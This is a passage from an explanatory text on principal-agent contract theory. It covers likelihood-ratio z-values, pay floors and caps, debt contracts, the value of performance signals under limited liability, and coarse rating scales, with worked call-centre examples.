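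A punishment of this kind destroys value, and the z-value measures how much. Suppose the agent loses p units of utility after certain records. To make him work, p times the difference f_L − f_H in the probability of those records must be at least c. If he works hard, he still suffers the punishment with probability f_H, so the expected loss is

c f_H / (f_L − f_H) = −c/z

where z is the z-value of the punished records taken together. If the call centre punishes only D, with a z-value of −2.5, the expected loss is 0.4. If it punishes C as well, the z-value is −1.17 and the loss is 0.86.

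Punishing only D is much less wasteful, so the principal would like to promise to overlook C. Zhu argues that she cannot keep this promise. For a given punishment p, slacking raises the agent's expected punishment by 0.25p if she punishes only D, and by 0.35p if she punishes C too. Effort is continuous in his model, so the larger difference makes the agent work harder. Every report leaves the principal equally well off afterwards, so at the start of each period she chooses the way of reporting that gets the most effort from him. The agent expects this, and the two agree in advance to reduce the punishment for failure. A principal who could not tell C from A or B would avoid the problem.

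In Zhu's main example, the damage from extra information is total. The principal first sees only rare accidents, which become less likely as effort rises. Then she also gets a continuous measure of performance that moves up or down by a tiny step in each short period, slightly more often up if the agent works harder. Suppose each period lasts a ten-thousandth of a year, and an agent who makes no effort has about one accident a year. An extra unit of effort lowers the chance of an accident in a given period by 0.0001 and the chance of a downward step by 0.005. Because effort changes the chance of a downward step fifty times as much, the principal fails the agent after every downward step.

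But downward steps are very weak evidence of low effort. At an effort of 0.5, the counterpart of the z-value is −2 for an accident and about −0.01 for a downward step. Even a hard-working agent has a downward step in about half of all periods. Firing him for these would be so wasteful that under the best contract he is never fired, and he makes no effort.

The remedy is to collect less information. If the principal measures overall performance only from time to time, each result is stronger evidence and she has fewer chances to overreact. Zhu takes this as an argument for some privacy at work and for hands-off management. Recording everything and looking at it only occasionally does not help, because the principal would still have all the weak evidence when she looked.

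The result depends on assumptions about the principal's reports. In earlier models of private monitoring by Jonathan Levin, Bentley MacLeod and William Fuchs, better monitoring never hurts. Those models allow any reporting rule that gives the principal no reason to lie, including one that overlooks weak evidence. Zhu rejects such rules as implausible because the principal could gain by switching to a harsher one before the agent chooses his effort. A firm with a reputation for fair evaluation might well keep to the lenient rule, and more data would then not hurt it.

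## Pay floors, pay caps and extreme punishments

The variance formula of the last section fails if it calls for a payment that nobody can make, as it did for the worker judged on two months together. Limits on pay are common. A worker without savings cannot pay his employer after a bad month, a minimum wage rules out very low pay, and a budget or a regulator may rule out very high pay. Such limits change which z-values matter, because evidence is useful to the principal only where she can still change the wage.

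### A floor under a risk-neutral worker's pay

Suppose the call centre cannot pay less than zero, and the worker's outside utility U is now 0 instead of 3. High effort still reduces his utility by c = 1. Suppose also that he is risk neutral, so his utility from pay is w.

If effort were visible, the principal would pay him 1. Without the floor she could do equally well with hidden effort, by paying him 1.86 after A or B and fining him 1 after C or D. With the floor she cannot collect the fine and has to rely on rewards. One unit of expected pay attached to record x makes working z(x) units more attractive, so the best place for it is the record with the highest z-value. A and B share that position, with a z-value of 0.5. The principal therefore needs 2 units of expected pay to make working 1 unit more attractive, and in general

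E_H[w] = c / z_max

where z_max is the highest z-value in the data. In the call centre this means a bonus of 2.86 after A or B, which a hard worker earns in 70% of months, and nothing after C or D.

The worker ends up with 2 − 1 = 1, although he would have taken the job for 0. Economists call this surplus a rent. He gets it because he could slack and still earn the bonus in 35% of months, which would be worth 1 to him, so working has to be worth at least as much.

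Although record D is by far the strongest evidence in the table, the principal gains nothing here by distinguishing it from C. She would like to punish D more, but she already pays nothing after either record.

Demougin and Fluet (1998), in *Mechanism Sufficient Statistic in the Risk-Neutral Agency Problem*, proved a general version of this result for continuous effort. The principal needs only a pass-or-fail summary of the data, however rich, and a single bonus. They distinguish this summary from a sufficient statistic because it discards information about effort that the principal cannot use. Their model also lets the principal fine the agent up to a limit L. In the notation used here, her expected cost is then the larger of c and c/z_max − L, so a call-centre worker who could lose 1 would earn no rent. A better outside offer also removes the rent. If U is 1 or more, the worker needs average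 pay of at least 2 to take the job, so the floor adds nothing to the principal's cost.

In one of their examples, the agent's work goes through several independent checks, and he gets the bonus only if he passes all of them. Suppose there are three checks, and a hard worker passes each with probability 0.9 and a slacker with probability 0.7. Passing all three has a z-value of 0.53, so expected pay is 1.89. If the principal forgave one failure, a hard worker would get the bonus 97% of the time and a slacker 78% of the time, and expected pay would rise to 5.17.

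Because only z_max matters for this agent, the principal can rank any two information systems, whereas Kim's criterion cannot rank every pair. This ranking explains the first row of Xia's comparison in the last section. A yes-or-no report that is correct 70% of the time has a z_max of 0.57, and a report that is sometimes blank but otherwise correct 80% of the time has a z_max of 0.75. The expected payment is c = 2 divided by z_max, which is 3.50 for the first report and 2.67 for the second.

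### A risk-averse worker and the shape of an option

If the worker again has square-root utility, and U and the floor are still zero, he needs a utility of 2.86 after A or B. The principal therefore pays him 8.16 after those records and nothing after C or D. Her average wage bill is 5.71, compared with 1 if she could see his effort. A guaranteed wage of 4 would give him the same expected utility, so 3 of the extra 4.71 is rent and the other 1.71 compensates him for risk.

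As long as the worker earns a rent, the principal's cost with square-root utility is

E_H[w] = c² / E_H[max(z, 0)²]

This resembles c²/Var_H(z), the agency cost in the last section, except that every negative z-value counts as zero. The cheapest way to motivate a risk-averse worker is to pay some reward for every record that is evidence of effort, while for a risk-neutral worker the principal rewards only the record that is the strongest evidence of effort. In both cases the principal pays the minimum for every record that is evidence against effort.

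Jewitt, Kadan and Swinkels (2008), in *Moral hazard with bounded payments*, worked out the best contract for any floor or cap. If m is the lowest permitted wage, then

1/u′(w) = the larger of 1/u′(m) and λ + μz

With a pay floor, the contract follows the ordinary wage rule except that pay never falls below the floor, and the multipliers differ from those without one. Pay stays flat up to some level of performance and then rises, as it does for an executive with a salary and stock options. In an earlier version of the article, Kadan and Swinkels (2006) point out that the unrestricted rule can't explain such contracts, because pay under it rises with every improvement in the evidence. They also note that if the participation constraint is slack, λ is zero and nobody should earn performance pay for results with a negative z-value. They conclude that a healthy firm that adds incentives to an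 already adequate salary has little reason to give its managers plain shares, which keep losing value as the price falls far below its present level.

A higher minimum wage can lower some workers' pay. In the earlier example with U = 3, the best contract without a floor pays 21.05, 11.64 and 1.12. The table gives the best contract for several minimum wages.

| Minimum pay | Pay for A or B | Pay for C | Pay for D | Average pay |
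|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.05 | 11.64 | 1.12 | 17.18 |
| 2.25 | 22.22 | 7.56 | 2.25 | 17.29 |
| 4 | 23.59 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 17.71 |
| 6.25 | 28.70 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 21.96 |

When the minimum rises to 2.25, the principal must pay more after D, which weakens the worker's incentive. She restores it by paying less after C and more after A or B, and the worker is no better off on average. At a minimum of 4, the best contract is the two-payment contract from the first section, which pays the same after C and D. Above 4, the worker earns a rent, and any further increase raises his pay after every record. Kadan and Swinkels apply the same reasoning to a retail chain that pays the minimum wage plus a commission on sales above a threshold. A chain that has to compete to keep its staff should respond to a higher minimum wage by raising both the threshold and the commission rate.

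A floor can also affect pay even if no one is paid the floor. Suppose high effort adds 8.5 to expected output. With no floor, the principal pays 17.18 on average for high effort and a flat 9 for low effort, so she gains 0.32 by asking for high effort. A minimum wage of 4 raises the average pay for high effort to 17.71, so she settles for low effort and pays a flat 9. An observer who saw the worker earning more than twice the minimum might wrongly conclude that the minimum had no effect.

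### Caps and the Neyman–Pearson test

A cap on pay spreads rewards over more records. Suppose pay must lie between 0 and M, and the agent is risk neutral and has no outside offer worth considering. An extra unit of pay after record x costs the principal f_H(x) on average and gives the agent an incentive that is worth μ f_H(x) z(x) to the principal. The principal gains from paying more when z(x) is above 1/μ and loses when it is below, so the best contract pays M above that cutoff and nothing below it.

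This rule is known in statistics as the Neyman–Pearson test. Suppose a test between two hypotheses must have a given error rate under one of them. The test with the lowest error rate under the other accepts or rejects according to whether the likelihood ratio passes a cutoff. The principal faces the same problem, because she wants a slacker to have the lowest possible chance of getting the prize for a given chance that a hard worker gets it.

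The contract can't provide unlimited incentives. The most that the principal can do is pay M for every record with a positive z-value, which makes working M × E_H[max(z, 0)] more attractive than slacking. High effort is therefore possible only if

M ≥ c / E_H[max(z, 0)]

In the call centre the average of the positive part of z is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so M must be at least 2.86. This happens to equal the bonus the principal would choose without a cap, because A and B are equally good evidence. With richer data, a higher cap saves money. Take the output that is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 around an average of 1 for a hard worker and 0 for a slacker:

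| Cap on pay | Output needed for the prize | Hard worker's chance of the prize | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.61 | 0.5 | 69% | 1.81 |
| 2.93 | 1 | 50% | 1.46 |
| 7.36 | 2 | 16% | 1.17 |
| 46.7 | 3 | 2% | 1.06 |

If the cap is below 2.61, no contract gets the agent to work. As the cap rises, the principal can offer a bigger prize for a rarer result, and expected pay approaches 1, the cost of effort, because z approaches its upper limit of 1 for very high output. This works only because the agent is risk neutral, since an agent with square-root utility would need an enormous prize to make up for the small chance of winning it.

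In *Midterm Review*, Cetemen, Kim and colleagues (2026) use this contract to explain why organisations review performance before a job is finished. Their explanation is meant for employers who cannot offer large bonuses, such as public agencies, and for fields where the main reward is fixed, such as tenure or a partnership. Their agent produces normally distributed output over time, like the agent in the table. If he works for a whole period and learns the result at the end, the principal needs a pay cap of at least 2.61 to motivate him. For half the period, at half the cost of effort, she needs a cap of only 1.81. Output from half the period is weaker evidence of effort, but the cost of effort falls by more than the strength of the evidence.

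The principal doesn't have a separate prize for each half, but Cetemen and colleagues show that she can reward the first half with better terms for the second. The agent needs some rent to work in the second half anyway, and the principal can make the size of that rent depend on how the first half went. Although the review score can take any value, the best policy has at most four outcomes. At the lowest scores, the agent leaves without pay. At higher scores, the agent continues and has to meet a tough standard at the end, and at still higher scores the standard is easier. When rewards are scarce enough, an agent with an exceptional score gets M at once and does no further work.

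If the pay cap is slightly too low for any end-of-period contract to induce high effort, a review during the period can make high effort possible. If the cap is high, the principal does better to wait for all the data. Reviewing too early is harmful because the results contain almost no information about effort, and reviewing late leaves little future work to use as a reward.

A cutoff in the likelihood ratio can also appear because the principal restricts herself to two payments, with no limit on either. Jeong, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics*, study engineering systems in which an agent chooses between two ways of controlling a machine or process, and the more effective way costs him more. They limit the contract to two payments so that the agent can easily understand it, and prove that the best rule for choosing between the payments is a likelihood-ratio test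 on the whole record of measurements. In one application, an insurer pays patients to exercise but sees only their weekly weight.

Suppose that a slacker passes the test with probability a and a hard worker with probability b. When the agent's outside utility is zero, the two payments in their solution give him utilities of

−ac/(b − a) and (1 − a)c/(b − a)

With a = 0.35 and b = 0.70, the payments are −1 and 1.86, the same as for the risk-neutral call-centre worker without a floor. The agent earns no rent because the low payment is a fine, so the formula cannot apply to an agent who can't pay one.

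### Debt as an incentive contract

Robert Innes applied the idea of limited pay to finance in 1990. In his model, a risk-neutral entrepreneur raises money from a risk-neutral investor and then chooses how hard to work. The entrepreneur cannot pay the investor more than the firm earns, and the investor will not put in more money later, so the entrepreneur's pay must lie between zero and the firm's entire output. The best contract under these limits has the cutoff form, and economists call it "live-or-die". The entrepreneur keeps everything if output passes a threshold and gets nothing otherwise.

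Such a contract invites cheating, as a small example shows. Output can be 0, 2, 4 or 6, and effort costs the entrepreneur 1.

| Output | f_H | f_L | z | Cheapest pay | Cheapest pay that cannot be gamed | Half of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −3.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 3.33 | 3 | 3 |
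| Average pay | | | | 1.33 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

All three schedules make working just worthwhile. Under the cheapest one, an entrepreneur with an output of 4 would secretly borrow 2, report an output of 6, collect 3.33 and repay the loan. The investor keeps 4 when output is 4 but only 2.67 when it is 6, so she would gain by destroying 2 units of an output of 6.

Innes therefore required that neither side's payment should ever fall as output rises, so the entrepreneur's pay can increase by at most 1 for each extra unit of output. The principal can only choose where pay should rise, and an increase at one level of output also applies at every higher level. The relevant z-values are therefore those of reaching at least a given level, which are 0.75 for an output of 6, 0.57 for 4 and 0.33 for 2. The principal lets pay rise as fast as the rule allows at the top and works downwards until the incentive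 is large enough. The investor ends up with the first 3 units of output, or all of it if the firm produces less, and the entrepreneur gets the rest. This contract is a debt of 3.

Giving the entrepreneur half of the output would cost more because it pays him 1 when output is 2, which is more likely if he slacks. The theory therefore does not easily explain why firms sell shares as well as bonds. *Capacity Constraints in Principal-Agent Problems* (2024) offers one explanation, which is that a further constraint makes the best contract a combination of debt and a fraction of the firm's equity. The best contract also depends on the distribution of output. In *The form of incentive contracts*, Poblete and Spulber (2012) define a ratio that measures the return to giving incentives in each random state of the world. The best contract is debt if this ratio rises from worse to better states, and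 a capped bonus if it falls.

Innes's result also depends on the entrepreneur being risk-neutral, because debt leaves him with nothing when the firm does badly. Kadan and Swinkels report a finding by Steven Matthews that debt can still be the best contract for a risk-averse entrepreneur if the two sides can renegotiate after he has chosen his effort.

### Rare and severe punishments

When there is no floor on pay and z has no lower limit, the principal can do almost as well as if effort were observable. Mirrlees discovered this in the 1970s for normally distributed output and continuous effort, and Holmström explains it in his lecture with two effort levels.

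When output is normally distributed, λ + μz is negative for low enough output, whatever the multipliers are, so no payment satisfies the wage rule there. Mirrlees proved that this is because no cheapest contract exists. For every contract that gets the agent to work, another that also does so costs slightly less.

For example, suppose output is normally distributed, as in the table above, and the agent has logarithmic utility from pay, with high effort reducing his utility by 0.2. If the principal could observe effort, the agent would accept a fixed wage of 16. Instead, the principal pays a fixed wage when output is at or above a limit and a much lower wage when it is below.

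| Lower limit on output | Hard worker's chance of punishment | z-value of the punished results | Normal pay | Pay when punished | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | −2.15 | 17.56 | 9.77 | 16.32 |
| −1 | 2.3% | −5.97 | 16.54 | 3.80 | 16.25 |
| −2 | 0.13% | −15.9 | 16.20 | 0.001 | 16.18 |
| −3 | 0.003% | −41.6 | 16.08 | about 10⁻⁶⁵ | 16.08 |

As the standard becomes more lenient, the punishment has to become harsher to keep the agent working. The average wage still falls towards 16, because a hard worker's expected utility loss from the punishments is −c/z, the same formula as for Zhu's firings in the last section, and this shrinks as z becomes more negative. An output below −3 is about 43 times as likely from a slacker as from a hard worker, so z is −41.6 and the hard worker's expected loss is 0.2/41.6, or about 0.005.

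Holmström compares the normal distribution to his sliding box example, where some outputs prove that the agent slacked. With a normal distribution, a very low output doesn't prove slacking, but it comes so close to proof that the principal can rely on it almost entirely.

Nobody writes contracts like these, and the basic model needs further restrictions before its predictions are believable. The example requires the agent's utility to be unbounded below, so that a punishment can always be made worse. A floor on pay rules this out if utility at the floor is finite, which is partly why Holmström assumed upper and lower limits on pay in his 1979 article. Kadan and Swinkels instead assume that the likelihood ratio is bounded, and can then prove that a best contract exists even without limits on pay. The example also requires the principal to know the probabilities of extremely rare events, which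 she could hardly learn from data. If she slightly underestimated the thickness of the lower tail, a hard worker might face ruin far more often than she intended, and he would refuse the job.

### Informative signals that are worth nothing

Limits on pay create an exception to the informativeness principle. In the call centre, the supervisor's note after C and the phone system's fault log after D both saved money when U was 3. When U and the pay floor are both zero, neither saves any. The note splits C into records with z-values of −0.2 and −0.8, and the log splits D into records with z-values of 0 and −5. None of these z-values is positive, so the worker is paid nothing after any of these records, under either utility function.

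Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, proved the general result for a risk-neutral agent. A signal has value only if it changes the likelihood ratio at the output where the evidence for effort is already strongest, because the principal pays nothing at any other output. In one of their examples, an agent produces high output with probability 2/3 if he works hard and 1/4 if he shirks. A second signal adds no information after high output, but after low output it separates a z-value of −2 from one of −0.5. The best contract pays nothing after low output in either case, so pay does not depend on the signal. They also give an example with square-root utility, which shows that the exception comes from the pay floor and does not depend on risk neutrality.

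Textbooks had treated the principle as more general than this. Chaigneau and colleagues quote Bolton and Dewatripont's textbook, which lists it among the theory's few general predictions, and cite Jean Tirole's conjecture that it holds under limited liability. Holmström had been more careful in 1979, when he suggested that it might fail if the principal could choose only from a limited class of contracts. The half of the principle that says a signal is worthless if it adds no information about effort still holds with a pay floor, because the averaging argument still works.

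The floor makes some other signals more valuable. Suppose the supervisor instead listens to calls after A or B, and a hard worker gets a good note 50% of the time and a slacker 40%. The z-value of 0.5 then becomes 0.6 after a good note and 0.4 after a bad one. If the worker is risk-neutral, the principal pays only after a good note, and expected pay falls from 2 to 1.67. With square-root utility, it falls from 5.71 to 5.49. So the floor reverses the earlier advice to investigate bad results.

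A pay floor also changes how information systems rank. In the last section, a worker with square-root utility cost the same to motivate with commendations as with complaints, because the two sets of z-values had equal variances. With U and the floor at zero, motivating the worker costs 7.5c² with commendations and 17.5c² with complaints. Commendations are now cheaper because the floor lets the principal use only evidence in the worker's favour, and a commendation is strong evidence of effort while the absence of a complaint is weak evidence.

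Larmande (2013), in *Limited liability, the first-order approach, and the ranking of information systems*, showed that Kim's criterion is therefore no longer necessary for one system to be better than another. For data with two possible outcomes, he found an exact criterion that compares the likelihood ratio of the high outcome only, together with the effect of effort on its probability. The call-centre figures have this form. If p_H and p_L are the chances of the good outcome, the cost with square-root utility is

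c² / [z(p_H − p_L)]

where z belongs to the good outcome. The difference p_H − p_L is 0.2 for both measures, but z is 0.67 for a commendation and 0.29 for the absence of a complaint. More dispersed z-values still never raise the cost when there are two effort levels, although they may not lower it. With continuous effort even that can fail. Larmande found that if the first-order approach is not valid, the principal may be better off with the system that Kim's criterion ranks lower.

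When pay has both a floor and a cap, extra information about high or low outputs may not change what the agent is paid. Suppose the principal in the normal example pays 2.93 for an output above 1, where the z-value is 0.39, and nothing below. An output of 3 has a z-value of 0.92. If a signal split this into 0.85 and 0.95, the agent would get 2.93 either way. Under this contract, a signal matters only if it moves some results across the 0.39 cutoff.

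Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb extend their analysis in *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (2017). They show that if higher output is better evidence of effort whatever the signal shows, a signal has value exactly when it changes the likelihood ratio at the threshold output. A signal that is informative only at other outputs has no value. A firm should therefore investigate middling results rather than very bad or very good ones. After a very bad result, the manager loses his job and bonus anyway, so learning whether he was careless or unlucky would not change his pay.

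Under Innes's rule against gaming, the threshold is the strike price of an option, the output above which pay begins to rise. Changing the strike price changes pay at every higher output, so a signal has value if it is informative about effort given that output is above the strike. Chaigneau and colleagues use this to explain why most loans do not tie the repayment to the borrower's credit rating. Suppose effort affects how badly a firm defaults, but whether it defaults at all depends on outside events such as the failure of a big customer. The rating is then informative about effort only when the firm cannot repay, and in that case the lender takes everything whatever the rating.

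A signal that looks bad by itself can also justify higher pay. Suppose a low credit rating has probability 0.4 if the manager works hard and 0.6 if he slacks, which gives it a z-value of −0.5. Among firms with a low rating, output is high 30% of the time if the manager works hard and 10% of the time if he slacks. Among firms with a good rating, the figures are 60% and 50%. High output combined with a low rating then has a z-value of 0.5, compared with 0.44 for high output combined with a good rating. The manager who succeeds despite a low rating has therefore given stronger evidence of hard work and should earn more.

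These results concern whether a signal should affect pay. In *How Should Performance Signals Affect Contracts?*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2021) study how a signal should affect pay that takes the form of options. They find that if the signal shows how precisely the share price measures the manager's decisions, it should change the number of options, so that more of the incentive falls in periods when the price is a good measure. If the signal is direct evidence of good decisions, such as low carbon emissions, it should raise pay by a fixed amount, which a lower strike price does. Many firms instead give managers more options for meeting such a target, which makes the reward for low emissions depend on the share price.

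## Sorting performance data into a few ratings

So far the principal has used every detail of her data for free. But a call centre that records its conversations has far more data than it could put into a pay schedule, and processing the recordings costs money. Li and Yang model such a firm. Its speech analytics software turns recordings into ratings such as "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory". The software uses server space and power, and managers can choose which features of a call it looks for, from emotional tone to particular words.

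In the model, the principal sorts the data into at most K ratings and attaches one payment of at least zero to each. She minimises average pay plus a processing cost. That cost depends only on how often a hard-working agent gets each rating, and it rises whenever she splits a rating in two.

The number of ratings is one measure with these properties. Another is entropy, the average number of yes-or-no questions, or bits, needed to find out which rating applies. Li and Yang suggest using the number of ratings for software that runs only a few times and entropy for software that processes many similar workers. They leave out the cost of recording devices and similar equipment, because that equipment changes what raw data exist rather than how the firm sorts them.

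The four call-centre records carry 1.85 bits of information. A and B have the same z-value, so if the software stops distinguishing them, it has to process only 1.16 bits and the best contract costs the same as before. The principal should therefore always merge data with equal z-values. She should also merge any two ratings that earn the same pay.

Further merging raises the wage bill. With U back at 3, the cheapest options are these:

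| Ratings | Bits processed | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| "A or B", C, D | 1.16 | 17.18 |
| "A, B or C", D | 0.47 | 17.44 |
| "A or B", "C or D" | 0.88 | 17.71 |

The last scale is worse than the second on both counts. The choice between the first two depends on the price of processing each bit. The third rating saves 0.26 in pay but takes 0.69 more bits, so it is worth adding if a bit costs less than about 0.38.

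### Why ratings are cutoffs in z

The z-value of a rating is the average z of the data in it. After merging data with equal z-values, the principal still has to decide which z-values to put in the same rating. Li and Yang prove that each rating should cover an unbroken range of z, with higher pay for higher ranges.

Their proof considers a swap. Suppose a low-paying rating contains some data with z-value z′, and a high-paying rating contains equally probable data with a lower z-value, z″. The principal exchanges a small amount of each, with probability ε. Both ratings remain as probable as before, so the processing cost does not change. But stronger evidence of effort now earns the higher pay, so the advantage of working hard grows by

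ε (z′ − z″)(u_high − u_low)

where u_high and u_low are the utilities from the two payments. A unit of this advantage is worth μ to the principal, the multiplier on the incentive constraint, and she can now cut pay differences until the constraint holds exactly again. A scale that puts stronger evidence in the lower-paying rating therefore cannot be the cheapest.

The swap also changes the best payments for both ratings, and with them the multiplier. For small swaps, these indirect effects cancel, leaving only the direct effect. A small change in the multiplier has no effect because it multiplies the slack in the incentive constraint, which is zero at the best contract. The lowest payment stays at the floor. Small changes in the other payments have no effect because, at the best contract, the cost of paying slightly more for a rating exactly equals the value of the extra incentive.

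The lowest rating on the cheapest scale then has a negative z-value and pays nothing. Every other rating has a positive z-value and pays more than the one below it.

The same argument works if the principal faces a participation constraint instead of a pay floor. Li and Yang mostly rule out ratings that depend partly on chance, because workers might appeal, sue or leave if something other than performance affected their rating. If the principal can use chance, and her cost depends on how much the rating reveals about the data, a higher z-value raises the probability of a high rating relative to that of a low one, and there are no sharp cutoffs.

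### How much a coarse scale loses

In Li and Yang's main example, the worker has square-root utility, the pay floor is zero, his outside utility does not matter, and z is spread evenly between −1/2 and 1/2 when he works hard. Processing costs depend only on the number of ratings. As in the previous section, expected pay for N ratings is then

c² / Σ πₙ max(zₙ, 0)²

where πₙ is the probability of rating n for a hard worker and zₙ is its z-value.

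With two ratings, the principal pays a bonus when z is above some cutoff t. A hard worker gets it with probability 1/2 − t, and the z-value of the bonus rating is halfway between t and 1/2. Expected pay is lowest at t = 1/6, which maximizes (1/2 − t)(1/2 + t)². At this cutoff, a hard worker gets the bonus with probability 1/3 and a slacker with probability 2/9, and the bonus must be 81c².

The cutoff is z = 1/6, so the principal pays nothing for data with z between 0 and 1/6, although they are evidence of effort. The bonus has a fixed size, so it costs her 81c² whether the evidence is strong or weak, but its incentive value is proportional to z. Here μ is 54c and the bonus gives utility 9c, so its incentive value is 486c²z, which is at least 81c² only when z is at least 1/6.

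In the same example, the indirect effects of a swap are small. Let c be 1, and suppose the principal mistakenly puts data with z around 0.4 in the lower rating and data with z around 0 in the bonus rating, each with probability 0.01. The direct effect is 54 × 0.01 × 0.4 × 9, or 1.94, while expected pay actually rises by 2.05, from 27 to 29.05. The difference of 0.11 is due to the indirect effects, and it shrinks to 0.001 if the swap is a tenth as large.

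For N ratings, Li and Yang find that the best cutoffs are

(2n − 1)/(4N − 2), for n = 1, …, N − 1

Every rating except the lowest then covers an interval of z of width 1/(2N − 1), and their z-values are 1/(2N − 1), 2/(2N − 1) and so on up to (N − 1)/(2N − 1). Adding up the squares of these z-values, weighted by probability, gives N(N − 1)/(6(2N − 1)²), so expected pay is

6(2N − 1)²c² / (N(N − 1)) = 24c² + 6c²/(N(N − 1))

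For c = 1 the best scales are as follows:

| Number of ratings | Cutoffs in z | Payments | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 0, 81 | 27 |
| 3 | 1/10, 3/10 | 0, 25, 100 | 25 |
| 4 | 1/14, 3/14, 5/14 | 0, 12.25, 49, 110.25 | 24.5 |
| No limit | none | 0 if z is negative, otherwise (24z)² | 24 |

A single bonus costs the principal only an eighth more than a contract that uses all the data. The worker is equally well off whichever scale the principal picks, because his expected utility from pay is always 3c, or 2c after the cost of effort. Finer ratings save money only by making his pay less risky.

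Each new rating saves much less than the one before. The third saves 2, the fourth 0.5 and the fifth 0.2. If every additional rating cost 0.3 to process, the principal would stop at four, and if it cost 1 she would stop at three.

The loss from a coarse scale is larger if the pay floor does not bind. Suppose the worker's outside utility is at least 5c. The principal then has to give him a good deal of utility anyway, so she can punish as well as reward. She should divide the range of z into equal parts, with the cutoff for two ratings at zero. The agency cost is 16c² with two ratings, 13.5c² with three and 12c² with all the data, so using two ratings instead of all the data raises the cost by a third. A binding pay floor reduces the loss from coarse ratings because the principal has no use for distinctions among bad results.

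Li and Yang's model implies that when information gets cheaper to process, firms should use more of it and pay workers less on average. As evidence they cite management surveys by Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen, in which manufacturers with better access to information technology had finer performance grids, other things being equal. At one end of the survey's scale, a firm gave each employee a red, amber, green or blue light, with blue meaning fit for promotion by up to two levels. At the other end, rewards depended on commitment to the company, measured by seniority.

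Li and Yang claim only that these findings are consistent with their theory. A well-managed firm might both invest in IT and evaluate its staff carefully, without one causing the other. The surveys also do not report the wage bill for a given level of effort, so they cannot show whether finer grids make incentives cheaper.

### Rating two workers together

If the principal has two workers, each data point has two z-values, one for each worker's effort, so it can be plotted as a point in a plane. Each rating determines both workers' pay. Li and Yang extend the swap argument to this case by weighting each worker's z-value by the multiplier on his incentive constraint. The best ratings divide the plane into convex polygons.

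With only two ratings, the boundary between them is a straight line. If the line slopes downwards, both workers earn the bonus when their combined evidence is good enough, which is team pay. If it slopes upwards, one worker earns the bonus when his evidence is good relative to the other's, and otherwise the other worker earns it, which is a tournament. To evaluate the workers separately, the principal needs at least four ratings, because each worker can do well or badly whatever the other does.

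The two kinds of evaluation have different costs even when the workers' luck is unrelated. In that case, as an earlier section explained, a worker's pay should not depend on his peer if information is free. Suppose two workers both fit the example above, with independent z-values and c = 1:

| Scheme | Number of ratings | Who gets the bonus | Total expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual bonuses | 4 | Each worker whose z is above 1/6 | 54 |
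| Team bonus | 2 | Both, if their z-values add up to more than 1/4 | 113.8 |
| Tournament | 2 | The worker with the higher z | 144 |

Li and Yang prove that if processing costs rise with the number of ratings, a two-rating scheme beats individual evaluation once processing is expensive enough. They present this as a formal version of two older arguments, by Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz for teams and by Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen for tournaments. In the example, however, the team bonus pays off only if processing four ratings costs at least about 60 more than processing two, which is more than the whole wage bill under individual evaluation. Processing costs alone would rarely be this high, but they could be enough to justify group pay where shared luck or teamwork already favours it.

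In their surveys, Bloom and Van Reenen found that firms with similar technology differ in whether they reward individuals or whole shifts and plants, and that group rewards were most common where firms had little access to IT. Li and Yang read this as support for their account, but add that the role of IT still has to be determined. Bloom and Van Reenen count individual rewards as an advanced practice, so here too good management might explain both the individual rewards and the access to IT.

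### Buying evidence until it is strong enough

Many professions, including consulting and banking, use single-bonus contracts, which pay a base wage plus a fixed bonus for good enough performance. A job with a flat wage and the threat of dismissal also has only two outcomes. Under the ordinary wage rule, a risk-averse worker should have such a contract only if the data have exactly two z-values. Most earlier explanations of these contracts assumed a risk-neutral worker, often with a minimum and a maximum on pay, like the capped prize in the previous section.

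*Optimal Monitoring Design* (Georgiadis and Szentes, 2020) explains single bonuses for risk-averse workers with a model in which the principal decides how much evidence to buy. The worker chooses his effort once, from a continuous range. His effort determines the average rate at which a performance measure rises, and random shocks push the measure up and down. The principal pays for each moment she watches the measure, and she can stop at any time, depending on what she has seen.

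When the employer stops monitoring, pay should depend only on the worker's final score, because the path that led to it gives no further information about effort. The score is the performance measure minus the value she would expect from a worker who chose the effort she wants. It is the counterpart of z for small changes in effort, and like z it averages zero for such a worker.

By choosing when to stop, the principal can produce any distribution of scores with mean zero and finite variance. The minimum average time she needs equals the variance. For example, if she stops when the score reaches 1 or −3, it ends at 1 with probability 0.75 and at −3 with probability 0.25. She watches for 3 units of time on average, which equals the variance, 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.

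The principal now chooses a distribution of scores and a payment for each score. For a given multiplier on the incentive constraint, the net cost of a score is the payment plus the cost of the watching time, minus the value of the incentive. She wants the lowest average net cost among distributions whose scores average zero. Plotted against the score, the net cost dips on either side of zero. A straight line touches the curve from below at two points, and the line's height at zero is the lowest possible average. The principal therefore needs only those two scores. She stops watching as soon as the evidence reaches either one, and she pays a bonus at the upper one.

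Georgiadis and Szentes prove that this is the unique best contract for utility functions such as the exponential, and for constant relative risk aversion above 1/2. They also need conditions on the cost of effort to ensure that a worker who can't gain from a small change in effort can't gain from a large one. Suppose the worker has logarithmic utility, the minimum wage is 1, and his marginal cost of effort is 1 unit of utility. The principal then watches until the score reaches about 2.85 or −0.55. She pays a bonus 16% of the time, raising the wage from 1 to about 8.9, and watching costs her another 1.55 on average.

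If the worker has constant relative risk aversion below 1/2, there is no best contract of this kind. The principal can get as close as she likes to the cost she would pay if effort were visible, by offering an ever larger bonus with an ever smaller chance. The worker minds risk so little that he needs little extra pay to accept it. Mirrlees's contracts approach the same cost with rare and severe punishments, which the minimum wage rules out here.

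The two-payment result depends on the principal being free to stop watching the agent when she likes. If she had to choose the watching time in advance, the score would follow a normal distribution and every score would earn a different wage. The result therefore applies better to evaluations in which a manager gathers evidence until she has made up her mind than to annual reviews based on a fixed set of data.

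### Two wages when data are plentiful

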